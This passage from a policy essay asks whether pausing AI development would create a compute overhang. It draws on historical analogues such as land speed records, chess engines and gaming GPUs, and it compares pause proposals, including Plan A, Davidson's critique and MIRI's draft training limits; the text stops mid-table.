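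He looked for a clear trend, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the trend. When he found this pattern, he checked whether something outside the technology had caused the pause and whether a better input had caused the growth. He used "input" to mean something a technology depends on heavily, such as chips for AI or engines for cars. He also tried to think of technologies that governments had banned and later fully allowed again. Only one case came close to what people expect of an AI overhang.

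### Land speed records

That case is the land speed record, the highest average speed anyone has driven over a mile or a kilometer. It rose quickly in the 1920s and 1930s and stopped rising in 1939, when the Second World War turned industry to other work. In 1947 John Cobb reached 394 mph in a car with piston engines, according to Lobner, and nobody beat him for 16 years. Craig Breedlove then averaged 407 mph in a jet car in 1963. Rival jet cars raised the record to 413 mph and, on October 5, 1964, to 434 mph, according to Michigan Public (2024). By November 1965 Breedlove had passed 600 mph.

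AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* puts the rate of progress at 1.8 mph a year just before this burst and 164 mph a year during it. The cause fits the idea of an overhang. Engineers had developed jet engines for military aircraft during and after the war, but private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 airliner entered service. Even so, the record did not quite return to its prewar trend, and it stalled again after two years.

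The timing fits less well. The war ended in 1945 and record attempts resumed in 1947, but the burst came 16 years later, so the end of the pause did not set it off. It began when a new kind of engine became available and someone put one in a car. Heninger suggests that if more money had been at stake, someone would have built a jet car sooner and progress would have been smoother. The rules may also have discouraged jets. The international motoring federation required at least four wheels and an engine that drove them, but Breedlove's car had three wheels and its jet did not drive them. Officials agreed only in December 1964 to recognize any vehicle that ran on wheels.

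The surplus was also small by the standards of computing. The power a car needs rises with roughly the cube of its speed because of air resistance, so going from 394 to 600 mph takes about 3.5 times as much power. A three-year pause on AI training could leave developers with 27 times as many chips.

### Pauses with other causes

Optical fiber returned more completely to its trend. Engineers rate a fiber link by multiplying its bandwidth by the distance the signal travels. This figure grew in a series of S-curves, one for each generation. Most new generations needed one major change in design, but the fourth needed three at once. It arrived late, and growth was then unusually fast. Particle accelerators show a similar pattern. Their collision energies rose slowly as each design neared its limits and quickly when a new design replaced it.

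Heninger did not count the two technologies because nothing from outside stopped them. Both cases resemble the situation Shulman and Sandberg described, in which developers have everything they need except one idea. A policy pause, by contrast, would hold back developers who already know what to do next.

Alcohol prohibition in the United States, from 1920 to 1933, looks more like such a pause. American industry improved its methods in the meantime, and producers in other countries kept making alcohol on a large scale, so American producers could have returned with much lower costs. Heninger found no cost data that covered both periods. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before, which does not suggest a sharp fall in prices. But consumption also depends on incomes, taxes and habits, and Prohibition ended during the Great Depression.

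Heninger's nuclear example is about what people expect from relaxing a restriction. The cost of building American reactors fell in the 1960s, then rose steeply as safety regulation increased. People who want to relax the rules hope to return to the costs of the 1960s, about a tenth of today's. If the old trend had continued, reactors would now be about a million times cheaper, and nobody expects deregulation to achieve that. But Heninger fitted his trendline to data from only 1963 to 1966. It implies that costs would have fallen by about 18% a year for nearly six decades, which he concedes is probably unreasonable. The price of concrete and steel would have stopped the decline long before then. Since the rules are still in force, the example also doesn't show what happens when a restriction ends.

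A reader of the survey proposed another case, the navies of the great powers between the world wars. The Washington Naval Treaty largely stopped them from building battleships from 1922 until its limits expired in 1936. Within a few years of that, the United States was building warships very quickly. Aircraft had improved greatly in the meantime, which made carriers far more useful. By the reader's count, American carrier strength grew about eightfold during the Second World War, with each small escort carrier counted as 30% of a full-sized one.

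Heninger looked for an overhang in the total tonnage of many navies. The American figures seemed to show one, and perhaps the Italian ones did, but those of the other great powers did not. He then learned that the data mixed warships with supply vessels and were sometimes wrong by a factor of about ten, so he stopped relying on them. He also pointed out that a navy's size depends mainly on how much its government spends, which depends on the threat of war. The United States would have built a large fleet to fight Japan with or without an earlier treaty. But the case does show that the crisis that ends a restriction can also cause a surge in spending.

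### How much the search can show

A policy pause on AI would have a cause outside the technology, an input that keeps improving, and an eventual end. Few of these cases have all three:

| Case | Outside cause | Input kept improving | Restriction ended | Faster growth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land speed | At first | Yes | Yes | Yes, for two years |
| Optical fiber | No | – | – | Yes |
| Particle accelerators | No | – | – | Yes |
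| Alcohol | Yes | Probably | Yes | No cost data |
| Nuclear power | Yes | Unclear | No | – |
| US Navy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with wartime spending |

The number of suitable cases matters more than the number of graphs. If catch-up growth follows a share *p* of pauses of this kind, the chance of finding none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If all 156 entries in the two collections were suitable and none showed catch-up growth, *p* would almost certainly be below 2%, since any higher value would give that result less than 5% of the time. With three suitable cases and no catch-up growth, the same test rules out only values above 63%. The table has about three suitable cases. Two had faster growth afterwards, for reasons that only partly match the theory, and the third cannot be measured.

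The method also makes it hard to count failures. Heninger first searched for the shape of an overhang and looked into causes only when he found it, which is a sensible way to find examples. He reports that many other graphs show a pause followed by similar or slower growth, but he does not say how many of those pauses had outside causes and improving inputs, and so would count against the theory. There may be few such cases, since Nagy and colleagues found that production of most of the technologies they studied had grown roughly exponentially, without long interruptions.

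His search is better evidence against the broader claim that technologies in general catch up quickly after a delay. Sudden jumps were uncommon in his data, and they followed accelerating growth more often than they followed a pause.

AI could still be an exception. A reader commenting at AI Impacts argues that most technologies are held back by research on the technology itself, whereas AI may depend mainly on compute, which keeps getting cheaper whether or not anyone pauses AI. Few inputs have improved as fast as chips. The evidence on task length supports this argument only in part, since better algorithms matter about as much as more chips. Another reader suggested a more direct test: studying industries in which an important patent expired and the price of an input fell quickly. The price drop would stand in for the end of a pause, and there should be many more examples.

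### Why catch-up growth might be rare

Heninger's main explanation is that temporary restrictions tend to last. The coalition that won a ban still exists when the ban is due to end, and the industry that opposes it has less money than before. He cites research by Zach Freitas-Groff on policies decided by close state referendums. The share of these policies still in force fell to about 40% over a few decades and stayed there even a century after the vote.

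Governments also tend to replace a ban with permanent rules. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. A conference at Asilomar, California, replaced the halt in 1975 with strict guidelines and a ban on certain experiments. Funding agencies have since relaxed some of the guidelines, but regulation is still stricter than before 1974. The recombinant DNA halt is the closest of Heninger's examples to a pause on AI research, though he does not measure how fast the field moved before and after it.

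If restrictions rarely end, a surplus of chips would rarely be released all at once. But history would then contain few cases in which catch-up growth could have happened, so its absence is less informative. And by the same referendum figures, about 60% of narrowly decided policies did end within a few decades.

His next explanation is that even a temporary ban drives away investors and skilled staff. Funding and enthusiasm for AI collapsed several times in the 20th century without a ban, in what researchers call AI winters. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* found that these winters had little effect on the compute used for well-known AI results, which doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012, roughly in line with Moore's law. Researchers who stayed or returned evidently used the computers of the day.

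That is some evidence that a slump does not stop AI from benefiting from better hardware. The evidence is not strong, because the older part of the analysis used only ten papers, with estimates that could be wrong by a factor of ten, and because the comparison concerns a small academic field whose members could do leading work on ordinary computers. Heninger's last explanation, that chip makers would lose customers, depends on whether a pause still allows companies to run existing models.

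Heninger concluded that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate than at a much faster one, though he still considered an overhang plausible. His search is a reason to doubt confident predictions of catch-up growth, but too few of his cases had an input like chips to justify much confidence in the opposite prediction.

### Modern chess programs on old computers

Researchers can measure a hardware surplus directly in chess, because programs from different years can play each other at any speed. In 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using 30 ordinary processors and 480 chips built for chess. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke asked how much of that hardware a better program would have needed. He simulated slower computers by limiting how many positions Stockfish 8, one of the strongest programs without a neural network,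 could examine. It still played at Kasparov's level with the computing power of a 100-megahertz 486, a desktop processor from 1994.

In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), Hippke repeated the work using direct measurements of how fast Stockfish runs on old machines. The new estimate was that an ordinary PC could have matched Kasparov in 1997. PC programs of the time did not reach that level until about 2006, so programmers had left about ten years of hardware progress unused, which Hippke equates to two or three orders of magnitude of compute. The dates are approximate because matching speeds to years before 2000 can be off by a factor of a few.

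The rerun also shows what extra compute was worth to a single program. Chess players use Elo ratings, under which a player rated *D* points above an opponent can expect a score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

with a win counting as 1 and a draw as one half. Hippke halved Stockfish's compute 12 times in a row. Grouping the halvings in fours gives three cuts of 16-fold each:

| Positions examined per move | Rating | Points lost | Expected score of the faster version |
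|---|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million → 1.1 million | 3302 → 3205 | 97 | 64% |
| 1.1 million → 68,000 | 3205 → 2802 | 403 | 91% |
| 68,000 → 4,300 | 2802 → 1903 | 899 | 99% |

The same 16-fold increase in hardware added nine times as many points on the slowest machines as on the fastest. A hardware surplus therefore helps less when a method is already close to the point where more compute stops improving its results.

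Running one program at several speeds measures the effect of hardware, and running two programs on the same computer measures the effect of software. The two effects are hard to separate completely because programmers design each program for the machines of its day. A modern program may be poorly suited to a 486, and an old program may not take advantage of a modern processor. Measuring this mismatch also requires running old programs on new computers. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) looked for such results in a large rating list and found none, because the list included results for old programs only on old machines.

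Running an old program on a new computer is also closer to what would happen after a pause. If developers stopped improving AI while chips got better, they would resume with old methods and new hardware. Stockfish on a 486 is the opposite case, because the hardware existed before the software did. Chess programmers were free to look for better methods the whole time.

They found those methods gradually, so the surplus never caused a large jump. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no advance in the best programs' ratings equal to ten or more years of normal progress. The most notable advance, in 2008, equaled four years, and part of it came from faster computers in the rating contest. A large surplus can evidently exist for a long time without any sudden change, as long as people find the missing methods one by one.

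The lesson for today's AI is limited because a traditional chess program needs no training and uses all its compute to choose moves, which corresponds to inference. Programs that use neural networks also performed worse on old hardware in Hippke's tests. Leela Chess Zero needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish to reach a rating of 3000 on an old Pentium, and large networks may not fit into an old computer's memory. If future AI needs a new kind of chip, counting older chips in full will overstate the surplus.

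### Graphics chips and neural networks

Around 2012, AI researchers began to use a hardware surplus another industry had created. Hooker (2020) recounts in *The Hardware Lottery* that researchers had most of the components of modern neural networks by the end of the 1980s. The main obstacle was that general-purpose processors did calculations largely one after another and spent much of their time waiting for data from memory. Several groups built special computers for AI in the 1980s and 1990s, but many of these suited methods other than neural networks. Those that were promising for neural networks did not last, because they had no consumer market to fund new versions.

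Video games supplied that market. Graphics chips perform many simple calculations at once, as neural networks require. Schmidhuber's survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) notes that competition for gamers drove down the price of these chips, and that using them could speed up training by a factor of 50 or more. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognize cats. A year later, Hooker writes, other researchers did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

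AlexNet, the 2012 network that persuaded many researchers to switch to deep learning, trained for five or six days on two gaming graphics cards. OpenAI estimates that this training took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Training GPT-4 took about 40 million times as much computation.

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) traced this growth through 123 important AI systems. The compute used to train them doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards. Three years at the earlier rate gives about 3.5-fold growth, compared with 64-fold at the later one. The faster pace has continued, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

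OpenAI attributes most of the growth up to 2018 to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them, and a smaller part to better chips. From 2012 to 2014, most of the leading results used one to eight graphics chips. From 2014 to 2016, most used 10 to 100, but adding more brought little benefit until researchers found better ways to divide the work.

Sevilla and colleagues found that the trend became steeper at the transition, and that dating the change to 2010 or 2012 makes little difference. There was no visible jump at the start. Researchers had been trying graphics chips for neural networks since at least 2004, so the surplus took years to come into general use. A more abrupt change came in late 2015, when large companies began to train models with 100 to 1,000 times more compute than the existing trend, starting with DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo.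 The companies already had the money and could buy the chips, so they needed only a reason to spend more. However, Sevilla and colleagues are not confident that these models form a separate group.

Researchers faced no ban before 2012 and had no earlier trend to return to, so the episode is evidence about how fast AI can absorb spare hardware, not about catch-up growth. Game chips turned out to be very useful for AI, which bears on one doubt about the overhang argument, that chips for phones or games might be of little use to AI after a pause. But AlexNet needed two cards in one computer, whereas a leading training run now needs hundreds of thousands of chips working together.

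Unlike researchers in 2004, developers after a pause would also already know that more compute helps and have software ready for it. That is a reason to expect them to use a surplus within months or a few years, instead of the decade it took researchers to use graphics chips.

### From surplus to shortage

Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), an essay by Steve Newman, explains the boom that followed ChatGPT in a similar way. In late 2022 manufacturers were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mainly for games, and chip factories could switch to AI designs fairly easily. A huge amount of digital text was available to train on, and most office work already happened on computers. AI companies could therefore grow much faster than if they had needed to build all of this themselves.

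Newman says the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022, which seems too high. He also gives a doubling time of seven months, which matches Epoch AI's estimate of 3.3-fold growth a year but implies only about 170-fold growth by May 2026. Either increase is far larger than better chips alone could have produced in that time.

By May 2026, in Newman's account, the surplus had become a shortage. AI agents can work for hours on a single request, so demand had grown faster than supply. Providers were tightening usage limits, and rents were rising even for four-year-old H100 chips. Albergotti (2026), in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*, reported in April that leading developers were worried they had bought too little compute. A few months earlier, the common fear had been that they were buying too much.

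When a large block of chips became available, another developer quickly took it. xAI was not using all of its hardware, so it rented Anthropic the whole Colossus 1 data center, which has about 300,000 H100 equivalents. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2.

The shortage had eased by late autumn. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply" over a period of weeks. Brokers also told The Information that some AI startups were quietly trying to rent out capacity (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*). According to Parekh's *AI* (2026), Anthropic had handed back some chips, and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had cut its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11.

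None of these reports estimates how many chips are idle. A modest excess of chips can cause a 30% fall in rent, and Anthropic's total spending on compute was still growing fast. AI companies probably use most of their chips, with small surpluses and shortages that come and go within months. A pause that began now would therefore start with little idle hardware, and nearly all of the overhang would have to build up during the pause.

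Developers could also switch chips from serving customers to training. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving customers. But developers can make this switch without a pause, so it does not add to the overhang that a pause creates.

The surplus factory capacity that Newman describes is closer to running out. He cites a forecast that AI will use more than half of the world's DRAM production in 2026 and 69% in 2027. If a pause sent some of that capacity back to phones and computers, AI companies could bid for it again afterwards, but the surplus would be in factory capacity rather than chips.

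## How the terms of a delay change the result

AI companies use most of their chips today, so a future overhang would come mainly from what people kept building during a restriction. Chips accumulate if a rule stops training but not chip production, and unused methods accumulate if it lets researchers look for new methods but not use them. A government that lifts its own rule can release the surplus slowly, but if the rule collapses, nobody controls the pace.

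### A temporary halt while chip production continues

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in an online debate in 2023 that a pause would probably backfire. One of her reasons was that overhang would make takeoff faster if governments halted training for a while and then removed the limits. She also expected alignment research to stagnate. She pointed out that before GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had no general-purpose AI to study and spent their time on theory and toy experiments, much of which proved of little use. The comparison isn't very close, because a pause on training would leave researchers with today's models to study.

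Belrose gave more weight to the problem of enforcement than to faster takeoff, which she ranked second among the harms. She argued that a pause in only some countries would push the work into others, and that a worldwide pause might need a global authority strong enough to become a permanent tyranny. She put the chance of tyranny at 30% to 40% if worldwide enforcement worked, and the existential risk from a technical failure of alignment at 1% to 2%.

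Another participant called this a straw man. The critic agreed that takeoff would probably be faster if governments stopped AI and then dropped all limits, but said that nobody was proposing this. Supporters wanted a stopgap that would last until permanent international rules replaced it. Belrose answered that those rules would probably never come, and that without them the stopgap would just be a temporary pause.

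Both sides therefore accepted the overhang argument for a pause that ends abruptly, but disagreed about how a real pause would end. Two of Belrose's objections also partly offset each other. If AI work moves abroad during a pause, foreign developers buy and use some of the chips, so fewer remain unused, and AI continues to improve. A leaky pause has other faults, but it creates a smaller overhang than a complete one.

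In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers what people alive now would lose from a delay. He assumes they have 40 years left on average and would have about 1,400 if superintelligence ended aging. Developing it immediately then raises their life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone. This holds for any *x* below about 97%. The calculation leaves out future generations, which many people who worry about extinction care about most.

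When Bostrom assumes that safety research lowers the risk over time, he finds that some delay is often worthwhile, usually less than ten years. Under many of his assumptions, the best course is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. Hardware grows little during a brief pause. If compute doubles every six months, developers would have only twice as much after a six-month pause. But because AGI would already exist, they could use the extra chips to run more AI researchers as well as more experiments.

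Bostrom also lists ways a pause could do harm, several of which affect the overhang. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again, even though developers would by then have more chips. Work might move to less cooperative countries or, under a national security exemption, to the military, so somebody would still be using the hardware. A pause might also cause a recession, which would reduce investment in chip factories and so shrink the overhang.

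### Slowing down without stopping

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed four ways to slow AI development in the United States. The simplest is a temporary pause during which companies use all their compute to serve customers. A milder rule would reserve at least 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research with published results, leaving at most 5% for making AI more capable. Another would let companies use AI in their research only if that AI finished training at least nine months earlier. The most ambitious would limit risk directly, for example to a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, as judged by outside assessors.

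All four options let companies keep buying chips, but they hold back different amounts of compute from capability research. One rule leaves 5% for that research. The AI Futures Project assumes that the published safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% would, so the effective share is 10%. If companies would otherwise spend half their compute on capability research, as in Gan's scenario, the rule cuts the share from 50% to 10%. At an elasticity of 0.5, research then runs at 45% of its usual speed, and an 18-month takeoff lasts 28 months.

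The milder rule leaves a smaller compute surplus than a full stop. After one year of the rule, a company has 1.9 times the compute it would have had at the same capability without the rule, compared with four times after a one-year full stop at the start of takeoff. The ratio has no limit under a full stop, but it cannot exceed five under the milder rule, however long the rule lasts, because research continues and uses part of the growing supply.

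The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the milder rule adds most of its extra time while AI is still relatively weak. In Gan's scenario, where research becomes ten times as productive during takeoff, AI gets halfway up the capability scale in month 15.1. The rule would move that point to about month 24.5, so roughly nine of the ten extra months come before it. The project would prefer the slowdown to come later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI can help more with safety research. It expects the nine-month rule to shift more of the slowdown to that period, because a nine-month-old model is much further behind the newest one when progress is fast.

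A limit on risk could also leave software efficiency unused that companies could draw on later. The AI Futures Project gives the example of companies agreeing to use algorithms that are safer but ten times less efficient. If the limit disappeared, they could switch back and get ten times as much effective compute without buying more chips. Almost all safety measures that use extra compute have this effect to some degree, though that is hardly a reason to avoid them.

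How long a slowdown can last also limits how much unused compute builds up. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted, so an American pause could not last much longer than that without giving up the lead. Compute that doubles every six months would quadruple in that time. International agreements could last years or decades, and the project warns that the unused compute could cause a very fast takeoff when such an agreement dissolved. Countries that had not prepared might even have to switch off most of their GPUs, which would remain ready for use.

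Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed much shorter waits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). A company that had built a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. If compute doubles every six months, it grows by a factor of 2^(60/183), or 1.26, in 60 days. The table compares this with the nine-month rule. Its last column assumes that the length of the tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every 131 days, the rate METR measured.

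| Wait | Growth in compute | Increase in research speed at an elasticity of 0.5 | Task length of the newest model compared with the newest one allowed in research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | × 1.26 | × 1.12 | × 1.4 |
| 90 days | × 1.41 | × 1.19 | × 1.6 |
| 9 months | × 2.8 | × 1.7 | × 4.3 |

The compute figures are upper limits on how much a delay could speed up later progress, because researchers could keep using the growing supply of chips with older models during the delay. Even if all research stopped for 90 days, progress afterward would be only slightly faster. By the formula used for Gan's pauses, a three-month stop delays the end of an 18-month takeoff by 1.1 months if it comes at the start, and by 2.6 months if it comes three months before the end.

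Repeated waits would have a larger effect. Suppose that takeoff requires four much stronger models, each of which has to help build the next. Four waits of 90 days add up to almost a year, and no amount of hardware can shorten them while the law remains in force. A short wait at every generation therefore prevents the very fast takeoffs that the formulas predict after a long pause, and it does not let much compute accumulate.

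### Holding back software while hardware grows

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a much longer slowdown, called Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to control AI development jointly and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the scenario, explains that both countries would put nearly all AI chips in data centers that each side could inspect. Together they would raise a ceiling on AI capability, then hold it in the mid-2030s at about the level of the most brilliant people. AI at that level would work on alignment and many other problems until it was safe to go further.

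Plan A limits the delay to a decade or two, and Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons for not waiting longer. Arms control treaties often collapse, and countries could secretly keep some chips and use them to get ahead. Better chips and algorithms would also make dangerous AI easier to train. Eventually a few scattered academic computers would be enough, and nobody could be sure that others were keeping the agreement.

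During this time, most progress would come from more compute, while the two governments held back new algorithms. Tom Davidson of Forethought objects that this would build up an enormous overhang. In the scenario, the stock of compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year from 2030 to 2033, or roughly 100-fold over the period. Growth then slows, but the stock still increases about another 100-fold by 2040, for a total of 10,000-fold.

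Davidson combines these figures with the project's estimate that ten times the compute makes takeoff about five times as fast. If the agreement fails in 2033, compute has grown a hundredfold, or by two factors of ten, so takeoff is 5², or 25, times as fast. A takeoff that would have lasted a year then lasts about two weeks. If the agreement fails in 2040, takeoff is 5⁴, or about 600, times as fast, and the same takeoff lasts less than a day.

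These results depend heavily on the elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.5, takeoff speed rises with the square root of compute, so takeoff is 10 times as fast in 2033 and 100 times as fast in 2040. The results also assume that extra chips can shorten every part of the work, although some experiments have to wait for the results of others. To fit a year of research into a day, researchers would have to find workarounds for nearly all of these waits immediately, with no time to test them.

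The table shows how much this matters if steps that compute can't shorten take up 10% of the original year, or 36.5 days. The 10% is only an illustration.

| | Agreement fails in 2033 | Agreement fails in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in compute since 2030 | × 100 | × 10,000 |
| Takeoff if tenfold compute gives fivefold speed | 15 days | 14 hours |
| Takeoff at an elasticity of 0.5 | 37 days | 4 days |
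| Fivefold speed, with 10% of the year fixed | 50 days | 37 days |
| Elasticity of 0.5, with 10% of the year fixed | 69 days | 40 days |

With fixed steps, takeoff never takes less than five weeks, so Davidson's most extreme figure is not believable unless nearly all research can happen in parallel. But his objection still holds, because a takeoff of 37 to 69 days is five to ten times as fast as one that lasts a year and would leave governments little time to respond. Including fixed steps mainly changes when that time is lost, with most of the loss coming from the first hundredfold increase in compute. The second shortens takeoff by only another 13 to 30 days.

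Forethought describes a software surplus as well. Under Plan A, companies could look for new algorithms but would have to publish them, and an international body would decide which were too dangerous to use. A country that broke the agreement could start using all the banned methods at once. As chips spread, more countries and companies would also have enough hardware to attempt a fast takeoff. Each would have more reason to fear that a rival would go first, and that fear could cause the agreement to fail.

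How much this should count against Plan A depends on what would happen without it. Davidson notes that if AI is already 99% likely to cause human extinction, a faster takeoff can't make the odds much worse. But if the risk is 10% because a shortage of compute would have prevented a rapid takeoff driven by software, building up the missing compute could create a new danger. So in the dispute over compute bottlenecks, people who think that experiments limit AI research have more reason to worry about stored hardware, even though they have less reason to expect a fast takeoff today.

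His comparison leaves out one benefit of Plan A. People would spend years using much of the new compute to run very capable AI, partly to study alignment. By the time the agreement failed, they might know how to build safer systems. But they would also be starting from more advanced AI, so they would be closer to superintelligence.

### Holding back hardware instead

Forethought suggests instead banning new data centers and chip factories, then letting AI improve slowly through better software. If the agreement failed, developers would have roughly the hardware they started with. They could add more only as fast as they could build new facilities, and a chip factory takes four or five years to build.

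Davidson accepts that capability gained from hardware is probably safer. Developers with plenty of compute can use very large models that reason in ordinary text, which people can read and check. If they had less compute, they would have more reason to use smaller models that reason in neuralese, streams of numbers that nobody can interpret. He thinks researchers will have to learn to align such systems eventually, and that less advanced AI could help them do it while no huge stock of chips exists.

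The AI Futures Project prefers hardware growth partly because algorithms spread easily. If researchers publish or leak a much more efficient method, a secret project can use it immediately, and governments can't take it back. A large data center is much harder to copy or hide. The AI Futures Project adds the condition that each side must be able to disable the other's chips if the agreement fails. Davidson doubts that a government would carry out a threat to do this, since it would expect to lose its own data centers in return. If the threat isn't credible, the case for storing up hardware is much weaker.

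Hardware growth also makes secret projects less important. According to Astral Codex Ten, the project estimates that governments could find about 98.5% of existing AI chips. If the remaining 1.5% stayed hidden and the known stock grew 100-fold, the hidden chips would fall to about 0.015% of the total. Under a ban on new chips, they would remain at 1.5% or more, and better algorithms would make them steadily more useful. A ban on new chips therefore makes a collapse of the agreement less dangerous, but makes cheating more dangerous while the agreement lasts.

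In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan, one critic went further and proposed dismantling the whole supply chain by destroying many existing chips, the factories that make them and the machines that equip those factories. The critic guessed that rebuilding it and training advanced AI again would take 10 to 20 years. If that is right, there would be time to negotiate another agreement if the first one failed. One of the plan's authors replied that the proposal might be at least as good as Plan A, but worried that a secret project with 100,000 GPUs could spend a decade improving its algorithms.

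The critic thought that most GPUs break after about five years, which would stop a project using hidden chips unless it could find replacements. If only 5% to 10% fail each year, as assumed earlier, between 35% and 60% would still work after ten years. So the strength of this reply depends on the failure rate, which people could measure fairly easily in existing data centers.

Governments could also control factories more easily than ideas. The same critic imagined regulators from several countries arguing over whether a small improvement in a training dataset was dangerous, while companies copied it. The critic doubted that regulation could do more than halve the speed of algorithmic progress. This is a problem for both plans, because Plan A has to hold algorithms back and Davidson's alternative has to make them advance slowly. If algorithms normally become three times as efficient each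 year and regulation halves that rate on a logarithmic scale, they still become about 240 times as efficient in ten years.

Davidson is unsure which approach is safer but would start with software. If readable reasoning turns out to be essential, governments can allow more data centers later, though construction takes time. If they start with hardware and then find they can't enforce the agreement, they have to destroy equipment that has become extremely valuable.

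The same problem would affect a late switch to a complete shutdown. According to thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Soares thinks the plan probably would not work as written but might produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut down AI development. The chips would already exist by the time leaders had that evidence.

### Why a fixed limit on training gets weaker

In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, published a draft international agreement that would restrict both training and chips. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4, and require countries to track AI chips. It would also restrict research that could make these limits ineffective.

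Such a low limit would create an overhang on its first day. Developers have already completed a training run 500 times the limit, for Grok 4, and they would still have the chips. At first, lifting the limit would only let them rebuild models like the ones they had before. As methods improved, the same chips could train much better models. An agreement that only stops new chips keeps this surplus from growing but does not remove it.

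Meanwhile, the limit itself would restrict training less each year. An H100 running at 30% of its peak speed takes about 926,000 hours to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. At $2.74 an hour, the transaction price from October 2026, that costs about $2.5 million. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* estimates that the price of each FLOP falls about 30% a year. The table applies that rate to the cost and assumes that chip speed grows 35% a year. The last two columns show how much compute it would take to train an equally capable model with the methods available at the start.

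| Years since the limit began | Cost of a 10²⁴ FLOP run | New chips needed for a 100-day run | Equivalent compute if algorithms improve threefold a year | Equivalent compute if they improve 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2.5 million | 390 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 5 | $430,000 | 86 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10 | $72,000 | 19 | 5.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 5.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Cheaper hardware lets more people afford a training run at the limit and makes a run above it easier to hide, but it doesn't let anyone train a better model within the limit. Better algorithms do. If they improve threefold a year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP matches GPT-4 after less than three years and Grok 4 after less than six. If they improve 1.5-fold a year, matching those models takes about 7 and 15 years.

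The slower rate may be more realistic under a strict limit, because some methods help more in larger runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites measurements in which switching from an LSTM to a Transformer was equivalent to using 6 times the compute at about 10¹⁵ FLOP and 28 times at about 10¹⁷. But those measurements used far less than 10²⁴ FLOP, so progress at the limit could be faster than 1.5-fold a year.

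Regulators could lower the limit as algorithms improved. If algorithms became three times more efficient each year, keeping capability constant would require cutting the limit from 10²⁴ FLOP to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP after five years. Unused algorithmic progress would then accumulate along with hardware, and raising the limit back to 10²⁴ FLOP would let developers apply five years of that progress at once. With a fixed limit, developers use better algorithms as they find them, so only hardware accumulates.

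Developers can also get more from a model after training by using more inference compute. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* warns that heavy use of it could undermine rules based on training compute. The data in MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* suggest that extra inference weakens such limits without completely breaking them. MIRI also considers an indirect route, in which a model uses extra inference to produce high-quality data for training its successor.

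If a pause limited training but not chips, users would still get part of the benefit of the added chips while it was in force, which is a reason to limit both. Suppose the stock of chips grows 27-fold during the pause and the number of customer requests stays the same. Each answer could then use 27 times as much compute. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that matching ten times the training compute takes between 9 and 90 times the inference compute. At that rate, the extra compute per answer would be equivalent to between 5 and 32 times as much training compute. The estimates are old, and the true gain varies by task.

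Limits on AI chips do not cover phones and personal computers. Astral Codex Ten reports Plan A's estimate that training one leading model would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers, linked together. The largest successful training run spread across many locations has reached only about 0.1% of the scale of leading models, and even that used AI chips. So consumer hardware is not much of a loophole now. But if algorithms improved threefold a year, the share needed to train an equally capable model would fall to 0.02% to 0.04% in five years. Gains that depend on scale or on fast connections between chips would help a network of phones and computers less.

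### Raising a limit in steps

A government that ends a pause on purpose can raise the limit on training gradually instead of removing it. How long the catch-up then takes depends on how much faster the limit rises than the compute available for the largest run. Let *G* be the yearly growth factor of that compute, and suppose that the limit rises by *G*^*m* a year after a pause of *P* years. The limit catches up after *t* years, when

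*G*^(*P* + *t*) = *G*^(*mt*)

The left side is the largest run the hardware allows and the right side is the new limit, both as multiples of the limit during the pause. The exponents must be equal, so *t* = *P* / (*m* − 1). The table applies this to a three-year pause during which chip production continues and the compute available for the largest run grows 4.5-fold a year. The last column uses Whitfill and colleagues' slope and leaves out improvements in algorithms.

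| Yearly increase in the limit | Time until it stops holding developers back | Growth in task length from compute alone |
|---|---|---|
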